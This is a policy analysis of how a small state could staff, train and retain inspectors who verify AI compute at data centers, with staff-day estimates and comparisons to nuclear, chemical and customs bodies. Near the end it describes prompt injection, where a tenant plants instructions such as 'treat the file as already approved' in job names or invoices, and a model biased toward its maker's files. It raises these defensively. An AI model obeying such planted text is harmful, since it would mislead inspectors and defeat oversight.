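The EU's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act, evidently sees a need for case officers, though the role may seem the easiest of the six to do without. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) invites applications from legal officers, paralegals and operations specialists as well as technologists. Their duties include managing case files and flagging missed deadlines. AI infrastructure specialists, who know accelerators and their supply chain, are one of the ten technical profiles listed.

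Language skills also matter. Newsday reported that a 2024 US Senate inquiry found Chinese companies were evading export controls partly because American enforcement had too few China experts and Chinese speakers. A small authority will receive contracts and logs in its tenants' languages, so a case officer who can read the largest tenant's contracts could save weeks of translation.

### Staff-days at the example site

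The staff-days below are an original estimate. The numbers combine the timings from the worked examples with judgment, and they could easily be wrong by a factor of two. They rest on these assumptions:

- A staff-day is eight hours, the staff already know their jobs, and the operator cooperates.
- The first inspection includes all four checks, with one month of accelerator-hours and one training declaration.
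- Inspectors scan every server and open 58 of them, working in pairs and taking half an hour per server.
- Over the next 12 months, they make two unannounced visits and open 58 servers each time. The authority accounts for the accelerator-hours every month, and tenants declare two more training runs.
- Management, training, travel and translation are extra.

| Role | First inspection | Year's follow-up |
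|---|---|---|
| Power or mechanical engineer | **10**: plans and bills 4, site visit 2, calculations 4 | **10**: monthly bills 6, two visits 4 |
| Customs analyst | **12**: import records 6, exports and transit 4, ledger 2 | **12**: one day a month on new shipments |
| Hardware inspectors | **20**: scanning 3, opening servers 7, spares and warehouse 3, comparing lists 7 | **24**: two visits 18, updates to the register 6 |
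| Cloud systems engineer | **15**: assigning servers to customers 4, logs and bills 8, network records 3 | **24**: two days a month |
| Machine-learning engineer | **5**: one declaration | **10**: two declarations |
| Legal case officer | **18**: notices and access 4, owners of tenants 8, questions and report 6 | **25**: new customers 12, missing servers and reseller 13 |
| **Total** | **80** | **105** |

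The total is 185 staff-days, slightly less than one full-time job if each person works 200 days a year after leave, illness and training. But one person couldn't do it, since scanning alone takes three people at a time. The busiest role needs only 44 days, so an authority with a single site like this one would need several part-time specialists and perhaps one permanent official to coordinate them.

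### Ten sites

The simplest estimate for ten such sites is ten times the work of one. Some tasks would take less than that, because the same tenants and freight forwarders would keep appearing. Others would take more, because servers could move between sites and inspectors would sometimes have to count two sites on the same day.

| Role | First inspections and a year's follow-up | Each later year |
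|---|---|---|
| Power or mechanical engineer | 200 | 100 |
| Customs analyst | 240 | 120 |
| Hardware inspectors | 440 | 240 |
| Cloud systems engineer | 390 | 240 |
| Machine-learning engineer | 150 | 100 |
| Legal case officer | 430 | 250 |
| **Total staff-days** | **1,850** | **1,050** |

The work takes about nine full-time posts at first and about five later. If the authority inspected five sites in each of the first two years, it would need four to five posts in the first year and about seven in the second. A director, cover for absences and someone to run the authority's own computers would add several more.

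After the first inspections, the power engineer and the machine-learning engineer would each have about half a year's work, and the customs analyst slightly more. The customs analyst could stay on the customs service's payroll, and a utility or an energy regulator could lend the power engineer. A machine-learning engineer would be harder to borrow, because the most likely lender may be a developer whose declarations the authority has to check. The authority could instead hire people who can do both the cloud and the machine-learning work. With ten sites, they would have 340 days of work in a normal year, nearly enough for two people, so the authority could still function if one left.

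Three changes in the rules or methods would upset these totals.

If every site made one declaration a month, at five days each, the work would take 600 days a year, enough to occupy three full-time machine-learning engineers. That rate is plausible because the 2025 draft agreement requires a report for any run above 10^22 FLOP, which a tenant using a tenth of the example site could reach in under nine hours.

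**Resident inspectors.** Two at each site would take 400 staff-days a year, more than twice the estimate for everything else.

To be fairly sure of catching 24 false entries, inspectors would need to open 120 servers per visit instead of 58, which would add about 23 staff-days over three visits to one site.

Remote checks could reduce the work. Avellar considers on-site inspections effective but labor-intensive, and would reserve them for high-risk cases. In a video walkthrough, an auditor tells someone at the site where to point the camera. Replacing one return visit per site with a video walkthrough would save up to 90 inspector-days across ten sites. Avellar warns that an operator can stage a video more easily than a visit, or generate it with AI, so video would be risky at the site with the missing servers.

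### A comparison with American export checks

Officers from the US Bureau of Industry and Security visit foreign buyers to check that they are legitimate and that American goods are where they should be. The bureau logged 2,988 of these end-use checks in the two years to September 2023, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026). It had 11 export control officers and one analyst abroad, and pairs of agents flew in from the US to cover other countries. Eight specialists at home chose the checks and kept the files, and each handled an average of about 187 checks a year.

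A small state's own inspectors may not be able to work at that speed. An end-use check covers a single transaction, whereas the authority has to account for a whole site and its tenants' work.

The American files show that record-keeping and follow-up suffer when a few people handle that many cases. The auditors reviewed 157 checks and found that 111 lacked shipping records or other evidence in the case system. Their sample included every check with a bad or inconclusive result, so the share may be lower among ordinary checks. For seven checks, the specialists couldn't find any supporting documents, not even the officer's trip report. When officers couldn't complete a check, the specialists were supposed to put the buyer on a watch list within days. In one case they took 706 days, and 15 buyers were never added. The bureau attributed this to a heavy workload after Russia's invasion of Ukraine,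 but the auditors also found that the bureau had no detailed written procedures.

The same office's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026) looked at 642 checks on goods sent to China and Hong Kong between fiscal years 2020 and 2024. It found 99 still open, including 23 that nobody had carried out. Managers learned of the backlog only from the auditors, partly because the case system couldn't send reminders.

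A small authority could avoid much of this with a single list of open questions and deadlines, if the case officer reads it every week, though more machine-learning engineers wouldn't have fixed any of it.

### Hiring in Brussels and London

The EU AI Office had more than 125 employees in 2025 and planned to hire another 35 by the end of the year, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. In 2026 it had more than 140, including over 40 in its safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Most of the safety unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, had argued that the safety and compliance units alone should have at least 200 people.

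The Commission expects to offer about 40 more contract posts in 2027 if the budget allows. The contracts run for one year at first and six at most.

Transformer blames low pay, slow procedures and nationality rules for the office's difficulties. Hiring takes several months, and some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. Applicants must be EU citizens, and Siddhi Pal, a researcher at the think tank Interface, says the pool of European AI talent is very small. Many of these specialists move to the US for higher pay or prefer cities such as London and Paris to Brussels.

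The UK's AI Security Institute, which studies the abilities and risks of advanced models, grew faster than the EU's AI Office. It had about 250 employees in August 2025, around 90 of them in technical roles. It can pay more than usual civil service rates and hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical roles. It started with £100 million, more than twice the AI Office's €46.5 million. At least two people left the AI Office for the institute in 2025.

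Both offices mainly need people who understand advanced models. Their hiring record is therefore good evidence of how hard it is to find machine-learning engineers, but it provides little evidence about finding people who can read a data center's wiring diagram.

None of these figures comes from a small or lower-income state, and they can't simply be scaled down. If the AI Office's staff of 140 were scaled by population, a country of two million would have less than one employee. Such a country would also have to decide whether to hire foreigners. It could perhaps reserve the case officer's post for a citizen and recruit the machine-learning engineer from anywhere.

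The Commission also competes with small states for their own experts. In another call for applicants, the European Commission (2026) especially encourages applications from nationals of member states that are underrepresented on its staff, including Estonia, Latvia, Luxembourg and Malta. Losing one cloud engineer to Brussels would matter little to a large country, but it might leave a small authority with no one who can read its job logs.

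### Posts and departures in Washington

The US export-control bureau is a closer match for the customs and inspection work. The GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that the bureau's funded posts rose from 403 in 2013 to 585 in 2024 and that it had no long-term workforce plan. Between 2024 and spring 2026, the number of people working there fell by 101, or 19 percent, according to a Bloomberg article that Transport Topics carried as *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*. At least 15 licensing officers had left, as had the director of semiconductor licensing.

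Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) that the average license application took 62 days in 2025, up from 38 in 2023. She blames staff losses for much of the delay. Those losses probably contributed, but Bloomberg's sources also describe a months-long pause in licensing and a bureau chief who insisted on reviewing nearly every license. People familiar with the bureau gave Bloomberg conflicting accounts of why staff left, and few of their reasons involved a shortage of candidates. The departures are therefore better evidence of how quickly an office can lose its experience than of how scarce specialists are.

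Meanwhile, enforcement has been growing. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had 12 export control officers abroad in June 2025 and wanted 30, according to *BIS head defends budget hike request* (Axios, 2025). Its enforcement agents then had an average of 26 cases and 19 leads each, according to the *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025). A year later, Kessler asked Congress in *FY27 BIS Budget* (2026) to increase enforcement posts from 299 to 669 and overseas posts from 25 to 65.

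The request suggests which skills the bureau thinks it lacks. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS looks to significantly expand enforcement in FY 2027* lists 290 additional agents, 57 people to generate leads and prosecute cases, 40 overseas officers and 38 specialized engineers. Fewer than one in ten of these posts are for engineers, who would also serve as technical witnesses in criminal cases. The bureau deals with all kinds of goods and brings criminal cases, so a small state has no reason to copy these proportions, but it could still have a few engineers support a larger number of investigators.

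Pay is a problem mostly for the machine-learning post. Transformer found lightly taxed AI Office salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, while technical staff at leading AI companies can easily earn more than a million. The American bureau pays better than the AI Office but can't match the companies. Its 2026 vacancy notices offer $102,415 to $158,322 for a *Computer Engineer (Cybersecurity)*, $121,785 to $197,200 for a *General Engineer* and $143,913 to $187,093 for a *Senior Export Compliance Specialist*. The compliance post is a grade above the general engineer's, so the figures don't directly compare the two professions, but they do show that experienced compliance staff are expensive. In a small country, banks will also compete to hire them.

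### Is machine-learning expertise the bottleneck?

In the estimate for the example site, the machine-learning engineer does 8 percent of the work and the cloud systems engineer does 21 percent. People with backgrounds in power, customs, auditing, hardware and law do the other 71 percent, and most states already employ such people somewhere. But a job that takes only 15 days a year can still hold up the rest of the work if nobody in the country can do it.

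American smuggling cases are a useful test because investigators have described what gave the schemes away. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* summarizes three. The largest involved at least $160 million worth of chips, which the defendants allegedly relabeled with an invented brand and declared as "adapters". In another, Janford Realtor, a Florida company with no legitimate role in the chip industry, ordered the chips and faked contracts with buyers in Malaysia and Thailand. In the third, the company was founded 20 days after the US began requiring licenses for the chips, named freight forwarders as the final users and received payments from firms that didn't appear in the shipping papers. It also failed an end-use check in Singapore.

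A customs analyst, a bank investigator or an auditor could have spotted all of these signs. The law firm also advises checking whether a buyer has enough power, cooling and floor space for the chips it orders, which an engineer from the local utility could do. The ownership checks in the Bureau of Industry and Security's November 2026 rule add more work of this kind.

But all three cases were about where chips went. Customs papers can't show whether a tenant that legally rents 512 servers trained the model it declared, so the cases aren't evidence that an authority could manage without machine-learning expertise.

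A small state can probably find most of the people it needs for three of the four checks at home. The bottleneck is real for the fourth, and its severity depends on how many training runs the rules require developers to declare. If there are two or three declarations a year, a part-time expert from a university would be enough. If each of ten sites declares one run a month, the authority would need three full-time engineers, and AI companies could offer them several times their salaries.

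The cloud systems engineer gets less attention than the machine-learning engineer but may be the more urgent hire. At the example site, the cloud systems engineer works more than twice as many days and is needed every month, even if nobody declares a training run. The local data center operator probably employs the best candidates, but an engineer hired from there couldn't inspect the operator without raising doubts about the result.

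### The people who build verification tools

The shortage is far more severe among researchers developing new verification technology. In *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, Cankaya, who designs such systems, describes a workshop in Berkeley, California, on verifying AI treaties. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, initiated the meeting, and about 40 people from companies, universities, think tanks and nonprofits attended. Cankaya calls the field "tiny and bottlenecked by talent and funding" and says mainland China has essentially no community working on AI treaty verification.

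Forty is the attendance at one meeting, so the field could be larger. The post is also an appeal for recruits and money, which gives its author a reason to stress the shortage. But it is a firsthand account, and it asks for cryptographers, specialists in data center networks, experts in sending data through chips as light, and hardware engineers from high-frequency trading firms. A small state is unlikely to have many of these people. A national authority that hosts verification equipment doesn't need them on its staff, but it would depend on them indirectly for any network taps and trusted facilities it might one day host.

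## Training and keeping verification staff

A small state can find most of its verification staff in customs, utilities, banks and universities, but each recruit will know only part of the job, and there is no inspectorate for AI compute to teach them the rest. The closest equivalents are the international bodies that deal with chemical weapons, nuclear material and trade in weapons components, which all train officials from countries with little expertise.

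### How existing bodies train inspectors

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which checks compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention, trains new inspectors for 14 weeks. Seven people finished the course in November 2020 (OPCW, 2020). Inspectors come from industry, research and universities, so most already have a profession before they start.

The IAEA's introductory course for nuclear inspectors lasts six months and has ten modules. *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) reports that 11 new inspectors completed it in the year to June 2025. The agency held 78 staff courses that year, 34 of them outside Vienna. Most of those 34 took place at working nuclear facilities, where inspectors could practice preparing, carrying out and writing up an inspection. The courses depend heavily on member states for buildings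 and instructors. An AI authority would similarly need a data center operator willing to host courses.

Governments can also send a young graduate to Vienna for about eight months. The IAEA's *2027 Safeguards Traineeship Programme* (2026) offers up to nine places and gives preference to candidates from countries whose nuclear industry is small, nonexistent or still expanding. Trainees mainly study how the nuclear industry works, from reactor physics to radiation protection, and get an introduction to inspection procedures. The stipend totals roughly €17,000, and the IAEA pays for the flight and health insurance. The programme has trained 191 people from 75 states since 1983, fewer than five a year, which is too few for any country to staff an office this way.

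Officials who keep a country's nuclear accounts usually get shorter courses. In the year to June 2025, the IAEA trained more than 358 experts from 147 states, or between two and three per state. Since 2020 it has also run COMPASS, a multi-year program for a few selected countries. According to the IAEA's *Progress brief Year 1 of the 2024–2026 cycle*, a visiting team first identifies what the country lacks, the two sides agree on a plan, and the IAEA then finds up to three partner states with suitable experience. In Bangladesh, the program included a course in nuclear material accounting and a mock inspection at the Rooppur power plant.

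All seven countries in the COMPASS pilot adopted new laws, regulations or procedures, though a country can adopt a good procedure and apply it badly. A Malaysian official quoted in the IAEA's *COMPASS* calls the program a "game changer" and credits it with better staff training, but the IAEA chose which official to quote. The agency plans a long-term evaluation.

The OPCW sets strict entry conditions for its national authority courses. It required applicants for one online course to complete five e-learning modules and submit a self-assessment and a training plan. It limits another course to people who already handle declarations or inspections and haven't attended in the past five years. These conditions cost almost nothing and leave more of the teaching time for people who will use the training.

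The World Customs Organization (WCO) teaches customs officers to recognize goods that could help build weapons of mass destruction. Many of these goods also have ordinary uses, and their tariff codes rarely identify them, so the officers face much the same problem as someone looking for accelerators among goods declared as "computer parts". The national courses are short; Malta Customs (2022) announced two, each training 25 officers over four days.

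The WCO can't teach everyone itself, so it trains trainers. In *Where there's a will, there's a way*, McColm, Vas and colleagues explain that governments nominate officers for a workshop, and those who do well then teach a course alongside an expert before they receive full accreditation. The pool has grown to more than 150 trainers from over 50 countries, some of whom are not yet fully accredited. According to the WCO's *Compliance and Enforcement*, fourteen members have reported that their accredited trainers now run courses in their own countries, and five more have licensed the teaching material.

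In Pakistan, the program began with one officer who attended a workshop in June 2016. By the end of 2018, the country had trained 83 customs managers, 299 frontline officers, and 1,232 importers and customs brokers. It had also created a national unit for these cases, which later placed teams at the two Karachi ports that clear more than 85 percent of the country's exports. Three-quarters of the people trained worked in trade rather than for the state. An AI authority could also train importers and brokers, since a broker who knows what an accelerator is will make fewer mistakes on customs forms.

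McColm and colleagues, who work for the WCO, concede that success is hard to measure, because counts of seizures and prosecutions leave out the shipments that controls prevented. Pakistan's figures show that the training spread and that managers took it seriously, but not how many more suspicious crates officers now find.

### A proposed curriculum

Nobody has tried the 12-week curriculum proposed below. It would prepare a customs officer, an electrical engineer and a systems administrator to work as one team.

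| Weeks | Module | Main exercise |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Together: accelerators, data centers, confidentiality, recording evidence | Open a retired server and match its labels to the software's list |
| 3–6 | Separately: each recruit's own check | Work through real permits, invoices or logs |
| 7–8 | Together: each recruit teaches the other two | Repeat a colleague's check on a new file |
| 9 | Mock inspection | Two days on site, three days writing the report |
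| 10 | Test with known answers | Assess 40 case files |
| 11–12 | Real inspection under supervision | Write the first draft of the findings |

Trainees learn about the hardware first because the documents make little sense to someone who has never seen the difference between a tray, a server and a rack. They cover confidentiality before the separate modules because real invoices and logs contain business secrets. The authority should replace company names with codes, using the same code for a company in every file so that trainees can practice connecting records.

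The customs officer spends weeks 3 to 6 working out how many accelerators were in old import entries, giving a range when the documents don't specify the configuration. Some files should include free-zone records and returned goods.

The electrical engineer works from generator permits, wiring diagrams and utility bills, and practices with Epoch AI's published formulas. The Federation of American Scientists' case studies of Ajman and Memphis also suit this module, because trainees can compare company announcements and permits with satellite images, then check their conclusions against the published ones. Google Earth Pro has free archive images. One of the guide's tips is that a building as large as a data hall but with only trucks and loading areas around it is probably a warehouse.

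The systems administrator has the most to learn, and spends two weeks on scheduler logs, bills and company ownership, then two on training runs. In the last two weeks, the administrator trains a small model on a few borrowed accelerators, then deliberately slows the network and removes a server. Causing these failures makes them easier to recognize in a tenant's log.

Recruits teach one another in weeks 7 and 8 so that the authority has a second person for each check. Teaching may also help the recruit who does it. Vesna Vrachar, a WCO trainer from Serbian customs whom McColm and colleagues quote, says she learned a lot from the participants.

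The host of the mock inspection, which could be a university computing cluster, plants about six discrepancies and gives a sealed list of them to someone outside the team. Three might be serious, such as a server with no accelerators inside, a rack missing from the floor plan, and two tenants that are really one customer. The others should have innocent causes, such as a motherboard replaced during a repair. The trainees have to find all the discrepancies and ask about them without accusing an honest operator.

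The final test has 40 files, of which 20 contain a planted error and the rest are clean. The examiner scores missed errors and false accusations separately, because a trainee who flags every file will find every error. A good question also lets the examiner see which mistake a trainee made. The example site's six import records would make a good question because the usual mistakes lead to different totals.

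| Trainee's answer | Likely mistake |
|---|---|
| 8,800 accelerators | None |
| 9,840 | Multiplied every listed unit by eight |
| 9,760 | Counted the free-zone arrivals twice |
| 8,320 | Skipped the "computer parts" |
| 6,880 | Mistook racks of four servers for single servers |

A test of this size is enough to identify a weak trainee but too small to certify a good one. If a trainee finds 18 of the 20 errors, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 68 to 99 percent, at 95 percent confidence. A trainee who wrongly flags none of the 20 clean files might still flag as many as one in seven over a longer run. The authority should repeat the test every year with new files and combine the results.

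The weakest assumption is that a systems administrator can learn to judge a training run in two weeks. An administrator could realistically learn to recalculate a declaration in that time, but probably not to tell a badly run job from a hidden one, so the authority would still need access to an experienced machine-learning engineer. The 12-week total is also a guess, based on the OPCW's 14 weeks for a different subject. The proposal also assumes that someone will lend a site and real logs. A university or a neighboring country would be a better host than the country's only large operator, which would learn exactly what inspectors look for. Another limit is that trainers can plant only the tricks they have thought of.

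### Whether trained officials stay

Training three people for 12 weeks takes 180 working days, almost as many as the first inspection of the example site and a year of follow-up combined. The authority loses a third of that training each time one of them leaves. If each has a 10 percent chance of leaving in any year, the chance that all three are still there after three years is 39 percent. A 10 percent rate is a reasonable assumption, since the American export-control bureau's staff shrank by 19 percent in about two years.

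Specialists who are still interested in the work may leave it for lack of funding. Gallucci and Poe (2015), in *Safeguards Workforce Repatriation, Retention and Utilization*, interviewed 11 Americans who had returned from jobs at the IAEA, and none had looked for work outside nuclear safeguards. In a follow-up survey with 20 replies, more than half of the respondents spent less than one day a week on safeguards, and five spent no time on it, mostly because their employers had no money for such projects. Both samples are small and include only people who came home, so they don't show how many stayed abroad.

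An authority with one site could easily waste its specialists in the same way. The example site needs a machine-learning engineer for only 15 days in the first year, and an engineer who spends the rest of the year on unrelated paperwork is likely to look for another job. Combining the post with related work, such as running a public computing cluster, would keep the skills in use. Among Gallucci and Poe's respondents, 90 percent called work that matched their interests and expertise critical, and they ranked it above secure funding. However, people who cared more about money may have left the field before the survey.

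**Service bonds.** Trainees on the IAEA's program promise to return home and work in the nuclear field for at least two years. In the 2025 application form, *Safeguards Traineeship Programme for Young Graduates and Junior Professionals*, the government promises in turn to find a suitable post for any trainee the IAEA doesn't hire. The government's promise may matter more, because a bond is of little use if the trainee comes home to a job that doesn't need the training. The form sets no penalty for breaking either promise.

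A financial penalty would make a bond stronger, but officials could still leave by paying it. If an official had to repay €20,000, a local bank might hesitate to hire them, but an AI company could cover the sum with a signing bonus. A bond would therefore work least well for the machine-learning engineer, who would be the hardest to replace.

Pay supplements are just as hard to assess. The UK's AI Security Institute outgrew the EU's AI Office, but flexible pay was only one of its advantages, and hiring figures don't show whether people stay. A small authority could afford a supplement for one or two computing posts, though colleagues would probably resent it. The extra pay might be easier to defend if it were tied to the yearly test.

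Secondments to an international body build experience, but they can take people away for longer than planned. Of the 20 people in the American survey, 15 had extended their first IAEA contract, many of them more than once. A state that lends its only cloud engineer for two years should plan for the engineer to be away for four. The traineeship carries a similar risk, because one of its stated aims is to produce candidates for the IAEA's inspectorate. The agency also asks trainees not to bring their families to Vienna, which probably rules out many mid-career engineers with children.

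An authority with a staff of five will find it difficult to rotate inspectors between sites to keep them from growing too close to one operator. Two neighboring countries could instead exchange inspectors for a few visits a year. The inspectors would see another country's methods, and both countries would keep their staff.

Some staff will leave anyway, so the authority should limit the damage when they do. Pakistan built the WCO material into its courses for new and mid-career customs officers, so the knowledge doesn't depend on the officer who first brought it home. Even countries with far larger customs services have to keep replacing people. McColm and colleagues report that after a 2018 exercise in which 114 countries practiced finding illegal shipments, participants listed training new staff among their continuing problems. A small authority could also keep a customs officer and a utility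 engineer in reserve, both of whom have taken the course and join one inspection a year.

### Inspecting a former employer

An engineer hired from the country's largest data center operator knows which records exist and which explanations don't make sense. But the engineer may still have friends at the company, own its shares, hold a grudge against it or hope to return. An official who hopes to work there has a reason to be lenient well before receiving an offer.

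The standard remedy is to bar officials from inspecting a former employer for a fixed period, such as two years, but in a country with one large site, that would leave the new engineer with almost nothing to do. Dividing the work would be more practical. The engineer can explain the records, while a colleague with no ties to the company chooses the date and the sample, questions the operator and writes the conclusion. If no such colleague exists, the authority should borrow one from a neighboring country. New staff should declare their shares and debts, and sell any shares in companies that the authority inspects.

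Departing officials know the authority's plans and other tenants' secrets. The authority can change its passwords and inspection schedule the same day, but former officials will still know which checks it usually skips. A ban on joining an inspected company for, say, a year would help, especially if officials also have to report job offers as soon as they receive them. The state would probably have to pay part of their salary during the ban, or few engineers would accept the post. IAEA trainees agree to stay out of commercial activities, but only during the training.

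### Contractors and experts on call

Contractors can handle short bursts of work, such as scanning a thousand servers. Auditors usually work for the company whose stock they count. Megaspeed, for example, hired the law firm that inventories its GPUs. For an official inspection, the authority should instead choose and pay the contractor, perhaps from a fee that all operators share, and should exclude firms that have recently worked for the operator being inspected. The contract should give the authority the raw scans and photographs as well as the summary.

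Officials also need to repeat some of the contractors' work. Suppose a contractor opens 58 servers and falsifies the results for ten of them. If officials reopen 12 at random, they have a 92 percent chance of finding at least one false result. Two people could do this in six hours. If they reopened only six, the chance would fall to about 70 percent.

Customs officers holding a crate at an airport may have only hours to identify a circuit board. Participants in the 2018 customs exercise complained that they lacked quick and reliable "reachback", meaning access to a specialist elsewhere who can answer technical questions. Pakistan's new unit provides this for its field offices. A small authority could sign agreements in advance with a university, a chipmaker and a neighboring country that set how fast each has to reply.

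Other governments can lend expertise for longer. India's national authority for chemical weapons mentored Kenya's in 2024, according to The Statesman's *OPCW discusses legislative frameworks, chemical safety during Asia meet*. Such help depends on the donor's budget and interests. COMPASS, for example, relies mainly on voluntary contributions.

In an October 2025 letter, the senator who introduced the Chip Security Act suggested that the US give Malaysia guidance and information for screening data center owners for Chinese Communist involvement (Cotton, 2025). Malaysian officials could learn a lot about shell companies this way, but an authority under an international agreement would have to apply the same methods to American, European and local owners too.

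### AI tools and their suppliers

AI tools may help most where staff are scarcest. A language model can pull generator sizes out of a long permit, translate an invoice, suggest what a vague customs description refers to, or write a program that compares a month of job logs with the bills. It could also help an official with little machine-learning experience read a developer's training code. How much the authority can rely on the results depends on the tools' error rates on its own kinds of documents, and it will mostly have to measure those rates itself.

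Nuclear inspectors already use deep-learning software to analyze surveillance images. The IAEA has authorized it at seven facilities in Canada and validated it for one in Japan. The agency reports that inspectors spend substantially less time reviewing images, but gives no error rates. Its practice of approving the software one facility at a time is worth copying, because a tool that works well on one operator's logs may make errors on another's.

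Two results from 2026 showed that good scores can mislead. The NBER classifier's totals were consistent, but that didn't prove it had rated any individual trade code correctly. The detector that caught every hidden training episode in its test could still produce more false alarms than the example site's inspectors could handle. Neither experiment measured how often a model misreads a packing list.

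Rare events cause the same problem in paperwork. Suppose 10 of 10,000 customs entries are false, and a tool flags nine of them along with 2 percent of the honest ones. The official then has about 209 entries to read instead of 10,000, but only nine of them are false. The tenth is among the 9,791 that the tool didn't flag, and if the official rereads 300 of those at random, the chance of finding it is about 3 percent. The official would learn the tool's weaknesses much faster by adding 50 invented false entries to the files and counting how many it flags.

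The companies under inspection write many of the documents that the tool reads. A tenant could put instructions for a language model, such as a request to treat the file as already approved, into a job name or an invoice line. The authority should test the tool against such instructions. It should also use ordinary programs, which give the same answer every time, for simple arithmetic such as calculating the unaccounted-for balance.

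A more awkward conflict arises when the tool's supplier is also a developer that must declare its training runs, because the authority would be using the company's model to look for faults in the company's own declaration. The supplier could also change the model without notice, and the authority might be sending other developers' confidential logs to a competitor's computers.

An open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download, avoids some of this. The authority can run it on its own machine without a connection to the supplier and keep the tested version indefinitely. Many such models would run on one server with eight accelerators, half the number that would trigger monitoring under the 2025 draft agreement. But open-weight models also come from developers, so the authority should test whether a model treats its maker's files differently. It could do this by changing only the company's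 name in a declaration and comparing the results. A second model from a rival supplier is a further check, although both may miss the same problems if they were trained on similar data. Someone outside both companies, such as a university or another country's authority, should write the test files and keep the answers.

### Judgments that officials have to make

An official must be able to decide whether two records are independent. A tool can report that the building-management log agrees with the job log, but the agreement means little if the operator's software wrote both. The official has to know where each record came from and which one the operator would have found harder to change.

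Inspectors should also make their own random selection of dates, racks and servers, because anyone who understands or controls a supplier's selection software may be able to predict the results.

Judging whether an explanation is good enough can require information that isn't in any file. An AI model can list ten innocent reasons for 24 missing servers, but an official who has stood in the warehouse and watched the manager look for the delivery receipts has better grounds for choosing among them. The same official has to decide when to stop asking questions and refer the case to the police, and has to defend that decision before a minister or a court. Saying that the software flagged the case won't be enough, so whoever signs the report should be able to recalculate the main figures by hand from the original records.
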